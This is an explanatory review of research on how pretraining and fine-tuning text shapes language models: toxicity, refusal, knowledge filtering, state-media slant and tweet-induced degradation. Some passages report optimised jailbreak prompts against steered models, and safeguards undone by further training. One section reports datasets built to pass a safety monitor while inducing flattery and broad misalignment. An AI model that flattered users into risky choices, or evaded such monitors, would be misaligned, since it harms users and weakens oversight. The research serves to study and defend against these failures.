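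The 4chan posts did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The models also got steadily better at identifying toxic statements.

Li and colleagues looked inside the models with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They fitted one to each attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) and measured how well it separated toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model whose training text was 25% 4chan than in the clean one. But more of its heads reached high accuracy, and those are the heads that matter for the next step.

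That step was steering, which shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. They had the models continue prompts from two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100 with the Perspective API. The last column below gives the average prediction error on ordinary web text, where a higher number means the treatment did more damage.

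| Training text | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
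| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until 4chan made up 10% of the corpus and then rose, though it stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean text.

The advantage is clearest with weak steering, where the 4chan model was much less toxic with almost the same error. It partly disappears with heavier steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model led to about the same error as strong steering of the clean one (2.85 against 2.88), and at those settings the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest toxicity of all but raised the error to 3.23, which means the model was about as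 uncertain as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely tokens instead of 14.

The DPO result matters more for ordinary assistants, since developers use DPO far more than steering. The 4chan model also did better after DPO, with almost no added downside. The 4chan text helped much less when the models were only trained on example conversations afterward. In that case, adding 10% 4chan text lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6.

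Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

The experiment used models with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and 4chan is an extreme source whose abuse is concentrated and easy to recognise. The size of the corpus may matter even more. Each model was trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens, so a 10% share of 4chan was about 2.2 billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like the one behind K2-Horizon, the same amount of toxic text would be a share of 0.015%. The experiment doesn't settle whether the number or the share of toxic examples determines if a model forms a clear concept of toxicity. If it's the number, a large corpus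 probably contains enough of them even after normal filtering.

The 4chan results also do not support leaving toxic text in the training data of a model that will be used without later correction. The models trained on 4chan text were worse before correction, and anyone with a copy of an open model can try to undo it.

### Removing harmful text or answering it

Maini and colleagues studied refusal, another of the four outcomes, and found a similar problem with plain removal. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on differently treated versions of the same web corpus, then gave them all the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterward, the models looked about equally safe. Because harmless extra training often weakens refusals, the researchers then briefly trained the models on school mathematics problems and counted how often they complied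 with harmful requests.

The model trained only on documents with a harm score of 0 complied 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

The improvements came from text the researchers added. They first had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to include an explanation of the harm. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. Adding these rewrites lowered the compliance rate to 33.6%. Turning the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons on the same subjects lowered it to 20.0%.

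In the last step, the researchers labeled harmful text by scattering a special warning marker through it during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, their program looked one token ahead and dropped the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the marker was introduced only in post-training.

So *Safety Pretraining* is strong evidence for changing the pretraining text, but only weak evidence for filtering it. The drop from 38.8% to 8.4% is much larger than the 5-point rise from filtering alone, and it required the developer to keep harmful pages as raw material. Average scores on standard ability tests hardly changed, at 42.8% for raw text and 42.9% with all the added text.

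### Removing knowledge

The case for filtering is much stronger when the aim is to remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filtered biology documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, after removing the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model filtered with the blocklist alone scored 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered model scored 24.4%, no better than chance.

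Filtering did little harm to general ability. The average score on four standard tests was 56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with the blocklist. The average was 57.9% when, in the last stage of training, the classifier restored some of the text the blocklist had removed. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models were resistant to learning the missing subject, even after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Safeguards added in post-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the extra training was on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models.

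A model trained on filtered text can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. An assistant that can search the web could therefore recover much of what its developer removed.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens is more effective than filtering documents, and that both methods work better on larger models. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical content as a harmless test case. To predict medical text as badly as their largest token-filtered model, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

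They also compared filtering with a leading method for making a trained model forget a subject. After strict token filtering, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the largest models' medical knowledge as after the forgetting method. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues report a far larger advantage for document filtering, though the two teams studied different subjects and model sizes and compared filtering with different safeguards.

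### Why manners are harder to filter out than facts

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for the conflicting results. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't infer them. Insulting people or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. Li and colleagues' results support this, since most of the toxicity was present even without 4chan text. Their clean model, trained on almost no toxic text, scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, compared with 49.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

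The prompt probably supplies part of what the filter removed. Many ToxiGen prompts are themselves hostile statements about a minority, and continuing in the same tone requires little more than competence in English. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biology questions when given the right passage. But a prompt has to contain the actual information for a technical answer, whereas a few hostile words are enough to set a tone.

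O'Brien and colleagues also tested two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt with further training, and it was much easier to corrupt with a prompt containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

Another reason is what post-training has to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. After strict token filtering, the models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused other questions no more often, probably because they only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because abusive sentences consist mostly of words that also occur in civil ones. To recognise abuse, a model needs examples of how people use those words.

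Filtering gives developers only coarse control, even over knowledge. The filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to discuss one and refuse the other. The filtering method also matters, since after document filtering the model refused harmless general questions almost as often as medical ones.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. The studies differ in model size, subject and test, and none of them removed both a body of knowledge and a kind of conduct from the same corpus. If the explanation is right, filtering should affect the four outcomes differently. It could prevent a model from giving dangerous instructions by removing the knowledge they require, but it would do less for civility or honesty. Tice and colleagues' result fits this, since removing most text about AI left much of their model's misaligned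 behaviour in place. Political slant would involve both knowledge and conduct. A model can't describe a massacre that its training text never mentions, but it can pick up a government's tone from almost anything the government publishes.

### Harmful lessons in harmless-looking text

All of these filters judge a document by its content, but some text changes a model's behaviour without containing anything a filter would flag. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote sets of 1,000 example conversations that each had one narrow flaw, such as flattering users in a particular field. They kept only conversations that an automatic safety monitor had passed. They trained existing models on each set and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, using multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer. In one question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk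 investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea.

Training on this text often made models give more misaligned answers in areas well outside the original flaw. GPT-4.1, for example, misbehaved more in several unrelated ways after training on one narrow dataset. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data that passed safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

Reading the training text more carefully helps predict whether it will increase misbehaviour, but not by itself. When Chen and colleagues asked leading models to make this prediction from the text, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. A more complex system reached 69.7%. It had one model inspect the whole set and rate how consistently and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour, then combined these ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour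 was and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The ratings also helped identify harmful examples that OpenAI's filter for customers' training data had missed.

The benefit for real training text is less certain. Chen and colleagues removed the examples that their system flagged in UltraChat, a widely used collection of conversations. In most cases the resulting models gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions, but they did little better in open-ended conversations.

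These experiments all used small sets of text after pretraining, and Chen and colleagues designed many of the sets to get past a monitor. In a pretraining corpus, a thousand such conversations would be a tiny fraction of the text, and the effect might vanish. But the experiments show a weakness in judging documents one at a time. A single flattering answer looks like politeness, and only someone who reads many of them together can see the pattern. Platform moderators also usually judge posts one at a time, so they would probably miss it.

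### Filtering as censorship

The same kind of filter that removes biology from training text can also remove history. Ball and Hackemann object that alignment researchers are improving tools that censors can use, and they consider pretraining filters the most thorough of these tools. If a government relies on post-training to suppress a subject, the knowledge stays in the model, and users may find ways to reach it. Users can't get that knowledge from a model whose training text never included the subject.

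They argue that this is already happening, citing a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also built a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training.

One reply is that censors didn't need alignment research to learn about keyword lists. Ball and Hackemann themselves accept that this research is necessary to prevent serious harm, and they don't want to stop it. They also concede that filtering a pretraining corpus is practical only for actors with a lot of money, expertise and control over the whole training process.

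That concession may not hold for long. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, a trivial sum for a government, although the models were well behind the best of their size. Research has also improved filters in ways that would help a censor. Keyword lists are crude, but a good classifier can remove a viewpoint and leave the surrounding subject intact. O'Brien and colleagues value durability in a safeguard, and it would be just as useful to a censor who wanted to stop people from restoring a banned subject to a model.

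Openness about filtering solves only part of the problem. Maini and colleagues propose that every published corpus come with a report on how much harmful text it contains, and of what kinds. Such a report would describe the text that remains, but not what a censor had removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining text, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

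Filtering has the same limits when censors do it. If a filtered model can use a biology passage in its prompt, it can presumably also use one about Tiananmen Square. An assistant that can search the open web could still find the history removed from its training text, unless the government also controlled its search results.

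## Do models trained on censored and uncensored text turn out differently?

The Chinese government censors one of the two large Chinese-language encyclopaedias and blocks the other, and developers have trained software on both. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared the word associations a program learns from each. Those learned from the censored encyclopaedia were less favourable to democracy and protest, and much more favourable to the Communist Party. Later studies of large language models suggest a similar pattern, but the researchers changed the training text themselves in only one of them.

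### Two encyclopaedias

Anyone can edit Chinese Wikipedia anonymously, and edits appear immediately. China blocked it intermittently from 2001 and has blocked all of it since May 2015. Few people on the mainland get around the block, so people elsewhere probably write most of Chinese Wikipedia.

Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu, reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders or the military, editors may cite only government media like the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Some subjects have no page, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create entries for the June Fourth Movement (the protests of 1989) and the activist Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

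In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, partly because China blocks Wikipedia. Baidu Baike's size makes it attractive to developers as training text.

### How the word test works

The comparison uses embeddings, as Habibi and colleagues did with tweets, but for single words. Each word gets a list of 300 numbers that depends on which words tend to appear near it. Another team had already trained embeddings on each encyclopaedia with the same algorithm, Word2Vec. To measure how closely two words $p$ and $q$ are related, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their lists:

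$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert}.$$

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a word $t$, a set $A$ of positive words and a set $B$ of negative words, the association is the average similarity to the positive words minus the average similarity to the negative ones:

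$$s(t,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(t,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(t,b).$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with "stability" at $(1,0)$ and "chaos" at $(0,1)$. If one encyclopaedia puts "democracy" at $(4,3)$, its similarity to "stability" is $4/5 = 0.8$ and its similarity to "chaos" is $3/5 = 0.6$, so the association is $+0.2$. If the other encyclopaedia puts it at $(3,4)$, the association is $-0.2$, which is 0.4 less favourable to democracy.

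Yang and Roberts did this for groups of words on ten subjects. They first rescaled both sets of embeddings to the same centre and spread, because separately trained embeddings don't line up, and they kept only words that occur in both. They then divided the average difference between the encyclopaedias by the standard deviation of the associations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{Baidu}} - \bar{s}_{\text{Wikipedia}}}{\mathrm{sd}(s)}.$$

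By convention, an effect size $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the example, if the average difference for the whole group were also −0.4 and the standard deviation were 0.5, $d$ would be −0.8.

The researchers used two lists of positive and negative words. One drew on themes of Party propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity as positive and words for chaos and decline as negative. The other was a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words. They also ran the test on embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*. A negative number below means that the source was less favourable than Chinese Wikipedia.

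| Subject | Baidu Baike, propaganda words | Baidu Baike, general words | *People's Daily*, propaganda words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| Figures the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
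| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Figures the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.51 |

Most of the differences are in the direction censorship would predict, and on most subjects Baidu Baike differs from Wikipedia in the same direction as the *People's Daily* does. But with the propaganda words, the differences between the encyclopaedias on elections, surveillance and historical events could easily be due to chance. Freedom and collective action look worse in Baidu Baike only when the comparison is with stability and chaos. The encyclopaedias hardly differ on general approval, so Baidu Baike seems to associate protest with disorder more than with badness in general.

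The figures the Party denounces, including dissidents such as Ai Weiwei and Chen Guangcheng, are the exception. Baidu Baike associates them with chaos and decline, but its associations between them and the general words are more favourable than Wikipedia's. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to acquire clear associations. They counted the pages that linked to each of 18 such figures, and Chinese Wikipedia had more for two thirds of them, despite being a sixteenth of Baidu Baike's size.

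### Slanted but equally accurate

Yang and Roberts then tested whether the associations affect a practical program. They trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same hand-labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. They tested the classifiers on about 12,600 Google News headlines that contained words from the ten subjects.

The classifiers were almost equally accurate whether they used Baidu Baike or Wikipedia. The best of the three kinds, a small neural network, was 82.8% accurate with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia. But their errors differed, with the Baidu Baike versions rating headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about leaders the Party praises more positively. One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as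 Taiwan does. Human readers and a Wikipedia version labelled it positive, but the matching Baidu Baike version labelled it negative.

Baidu Baike gave slightly higher accuracy than the other encyclopaedia in all three cases, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it and seen no sign of the slant. But associations in the embeddings don't carry over to behaviour in a simple way. The difference for the Communist Party was the largest in the embeddings but almost absent in the classifiers. For freedom, the difference shrank from 0.13 with the simplest classifier to 0.04 with the neural network.

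Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopaedias. Censorship affects who becomes an editor and what editors know, as well as what reviewers reject. The editors also live in different places, and a Taiwanese editor and a mainland one might describe the Communist Party differently even if nobody reviewed their edits.

### State text in the training data

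Waight and colleagues, including Roberts, move from word embeddings to large language models. Their work consists of six smaller studies, most of them about China, and each makes up for a weakness in another.

The researchers first looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or curates, in CulturaX, an open corpus that developers use, made from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity between their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. Research assistants read pairs just above this threshold and judged that at least 85.6% of them involved copying, either from each other or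 from a common source.

3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. The share for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

In the article, documents containing state text outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's web address by about 41 to 1. That exaggerates the difference because it leaves out copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they searched for state text, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

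Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, though the true share is probably somewhat higher because the list of sites is incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. So a developer who excluded every known Chinese government and news site would still keep most of the state's phrasing. Most matches are also only partial. Official phrases spread across the Chinese web, and many of these pages mix a few passages of them with other material.

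Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised such phrases. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases that were common in state-coordinated media and rare elsewhere, gave each model the first ten words of each one, and compared its continuation with the real ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to the real ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

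A model could complete a stock phrase by guessing, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. The rates don't measure the share of state media that the models memorised, because the researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorised. A model that can recite a slogan also won't necessarily support the slogan's position when someone asks it a question.

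*Memorization Evidence*, on the article's companion website, reports higher recitation rates for models from 2026 than for older ones. Some of the increase may come from a change in method. The newer models were instructed to continue the text without commentary, and they could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which gave the matching program more text in which to find the phrase.

### Adding state news to a model

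Only the third study can show cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the training text. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, separately on three sets of Chinese documents. The first was news that the government had scripted. The second was news from the same state-controlled press that the government had not scripted, matched to the first by broad topic, year and length. The third was ordinary web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media. They then gave every version the same short post-training, almost all in English.

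The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compared each answer with that of the original Llama 2, which had received the same post-training, and picked the one more favourable to China. When a version had trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, at most about 3.3 million tokens, GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80% of the time.

Unscripted news and ordinary web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The one trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country" whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

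Single answers are noisy, though. When asked whether local elections are fair, the model trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer of the four, and the model trained on ordinary web text wrongly described China as having a multi-party system.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it spread to other languages, especially Japanese and Chinese in traditional characters, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. The effect also appeared in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

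State-scripted news can change a model's answers, and it does so more than other news from the same press. The size of the effect in a commercial model is much less certain, because Llama 2 was trained on the state news last, and the most recent training text influences a model most. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text, whereas a commercial model may have been trained on billions of Chinese documents.

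When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, all three kinds of text had less effect. Commercial developers post-train their models in many languages, so they may be unintentionally removing some of the slant.

### The same question in two languages

If a model draws mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should affect its Chinese answers more than its English ones. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on questions about other countries, about what guessing would give.

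The team then had models judge a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The difference wasn't smaller in the better models, possibly because larger models memorise more.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions people had asked. It took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

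The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer could end up in text that other people read.

Both audits show that the language of the question causes the difference, because nothing else about the question changed. They don't show that state media is the reason, since Chinese and English text differ in many other ways.

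The models in the article were old by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated the test in *Model Audit* on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Six models judged the answers. Unlike in the article, the team left out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

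Comparing a model's Chinese and English answers can miss slant that appears in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59% of the time, which looks like a mild slant, but its English answers already described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares the models with one another. On that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

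### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language. Each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English. They then compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

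In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, the Claude models' answers differed little between the languages, and the GPT models' answers were slightly more critical in the national one. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because the models avoid judging politicians. The companion website's *Cross-National Audit* found the same relationship in newer models.

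This study is correlational, and countries with less press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much they publish online and in many other ways.

### Could something else explain the difference?

National sentiment may explain part of the difference, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do. In the pretraining experiment, even ordinary Chinese web text made Llama 2 more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects from the same press, which national sentiment can't easily explain. The 37-country study is also evidence against this explanation. If national pride were enough, the models should be kinder about Norway in Norwegian and about Denmark in Danish.

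Some of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably when asked in Chinese. That fits the views of Chinese state media, which often defends other authoritarian governments, better than it fits pride in China. But if people in China learn about North Korea from state media, their own posts will repeat some of its claims, so researchers can't cleanly separate the influence of state media from that of public opinion.

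Waight and colleagues also tested models on a subject where pride should matter much less. They asked, in the languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own answer an estimated 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time if it had 98%. An institution that supplies much of the text in a language apparently has some influence over the answers in that language, even on a dry subject.

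Another possibility is that models are worse at languages with little text online, and that weak answers are bland and therefore kinder. Many of the least free countries in the study use such languages. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If weak language skills made every answer kinder, press freedom should also have predicted how kind these answers were, but it generally didn't. The one exception was that answers in the languages of less free countries leaned somewhat towards China.

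Translation could also create a false difference, because the judges always read at least one answer in translation. But if translating from Chinese made an answer sound warmer, the effect should have appeared for every country, and there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. In the 37-country study, the GPT results were the same whether the judge read the answers in English or in the national language. The Claude results were somewhat weaker in the national language but didn't disappear.

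Using models as judges is a more serious worry, since a judge may have learned from the same state media as the model it is judging. The best check is the human raters, whose 75.3% for GPT-3.5 is close to the model judge's 72.6%, although they rated different questions. Correcting the model judgements with a sample of human labels changed little, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus rated Claude's answers similarly. The pretraining experiment used only GPT-4o as a judge, with no human check.

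These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose answers were always very slightly more favourable in Chinese would score 100%.

Together, the checks make it unlikely that translation or biased judges are the main explanation. They do less to rule out differences in post-training. Developers may have trained their models to give balanced political answers mostly in English, which would leave the Chinese answers closer to the base model's. The slant would still come from the state text, but the size of the difference between languages would depend partly on how well post-training covered each one.

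### Removing text and adding it

A government that controls the media both removes text and adds it. In the selection model, deleting criticism lowers the fraction of critical text that survives, $s_P$, and publishing official news raises the amount of favourable text, $w$. Either can produce the same ratio of favourable to critical text. Suppose people write 1,000 favourable and 1,000 critical documents about a policy. The government can make the ratio 2 to 1 either by publishing 1,000 more favourable documents or by deleting half of the critical ones. The total is 3,000 documents if it publishes and 1,500 if it deletes.

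The amount of text on a subject can therefore hint at whether the government added or removed material. Official phrasing fills documents about Party leaders and institutions, which suggests that the government added text. Baidu Baike's missing pages and scarce links for dissidents suggest that text was removed, and the result there was a lack of clear associations more than a hostile portrait. Similarly, in the earlier filtering experiments, models mostly became ignorant of subjects that developers had removed from their training text.

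Most of the study designs can detect only the addition of text, or only the combined result of addition and removal. The search of CulturaX and the memorisation test detect addition, because they find text that is present. The pretraining experiment also measures only addition, because the researchers gave Llama 2 more text and removed none. The encyclopaedia comparison and the audits of commercial models measure the combined result.

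The 37-country study can't separate the effects of censorship and propaganda either. Waight and colleagues repeated it with other measures of media control, including how often a government blocks political information online and how far the media present a single political doctrine. Both measures gave similar results, probably because governments that do one tend to do the other.

None of these studies trains models on two versions of a large Chinese corpus, one with political criticism and one without. O'Brien and colleagues ran that kind of experiment with biology text. Without a political equivalent, the evidence about removing criticism is much weaker than the evidence that adding state text changes a language model's answers.

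Removing text also has a limit that adding it lacks, because a government can delete posts only from sites it controls. Developers abroad can still collect Chinese Wikipedia, for example. But censorship reduces what people write elsewhere. Yang and Roberts cite research finding that after China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, even users outside the block contributed less because they had fewer readers.

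Any developer who crawls the web can pick up text from state media, which is often free to read while independent newspapers put up paywalls. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models this way, but they expect governments to try if they aren't already doing so.

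## Does text from loosely moderated social media make a model behave worse?

Training a chatbot's model further on tweets can make it more willing to follow harmful instructions. But in the main experiment on this, tweets chosen for their quality harmed one model almost as much as clickbait did. The experiment also compared popular tweets with unpopular ones, which is different from comparing unmoderated tweets with moderated ones. Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), is not a clear test either, because its developer's instructions explain its worst episodes better than its training text does.

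### The tweet experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, after the slang for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. They started with four open models that had already been through post-training: Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. They continued each model's pretraining with three passes over about 1.2 million tokens of tweets, then trained it on 5,000 example instructions and answers from a general collection called Alpaca so that it would work as an assistant again.

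The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first, M1, used length and engagement. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 of these reactions. For the second, M2, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by content. Junk included conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about exotic holidays, while control tweets had to be accurate, thoughtful or educational. Human annotators agreed with 76% of GPT-4o-mini's labels.

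The table shows how Llama 3 8B's scores changed as the share of junk tweets, as defined by engagement, rose. The model in the first row was trained on no tweets but had the same training on Alpaca. ARC consists of school science questions, which the model answered step by step, and RULER tests whether it can find information in a long text. For AdvBench, GPT-4o rated how harmful the model's responses to harmful instructions were, so a higher score is worse. The last two columns come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test about what to do in everyday situations.

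| Training text | ARC | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 33.5 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 | 21.9 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 | 21.8 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 47.0 |

Reasoning got steadily worse as the model trained on more junk, mostly because it began answering without reasoning first. The decline in reasoning was also the most consistent result across models. All four scored 3.9 to 14.9 points lower on ARC after training on junk than after training on control tweets.

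The results for conduct are less regular. AdvBench risk hardly changed up to 20% junk, rose by about 20 points at 50%, and then stayed level. Training on control tweets alone raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of its total rise. The score did not rise like this in every model. After training only on junk, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1 and Qwen3 4B scored 2.1. The junk also made Llama less agreeable and more Machiavellian, but more extroverted.

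### How much of the harm comes from the junk?

The safety results are very different when tweets are sorted by content. The next table gives the AdvBench risk for all four models when trained on only control tweets or only junk tweets.

| Model | No tweets | Control, by engagement | Junk, by engagement | Control, by content | Junk, by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
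| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
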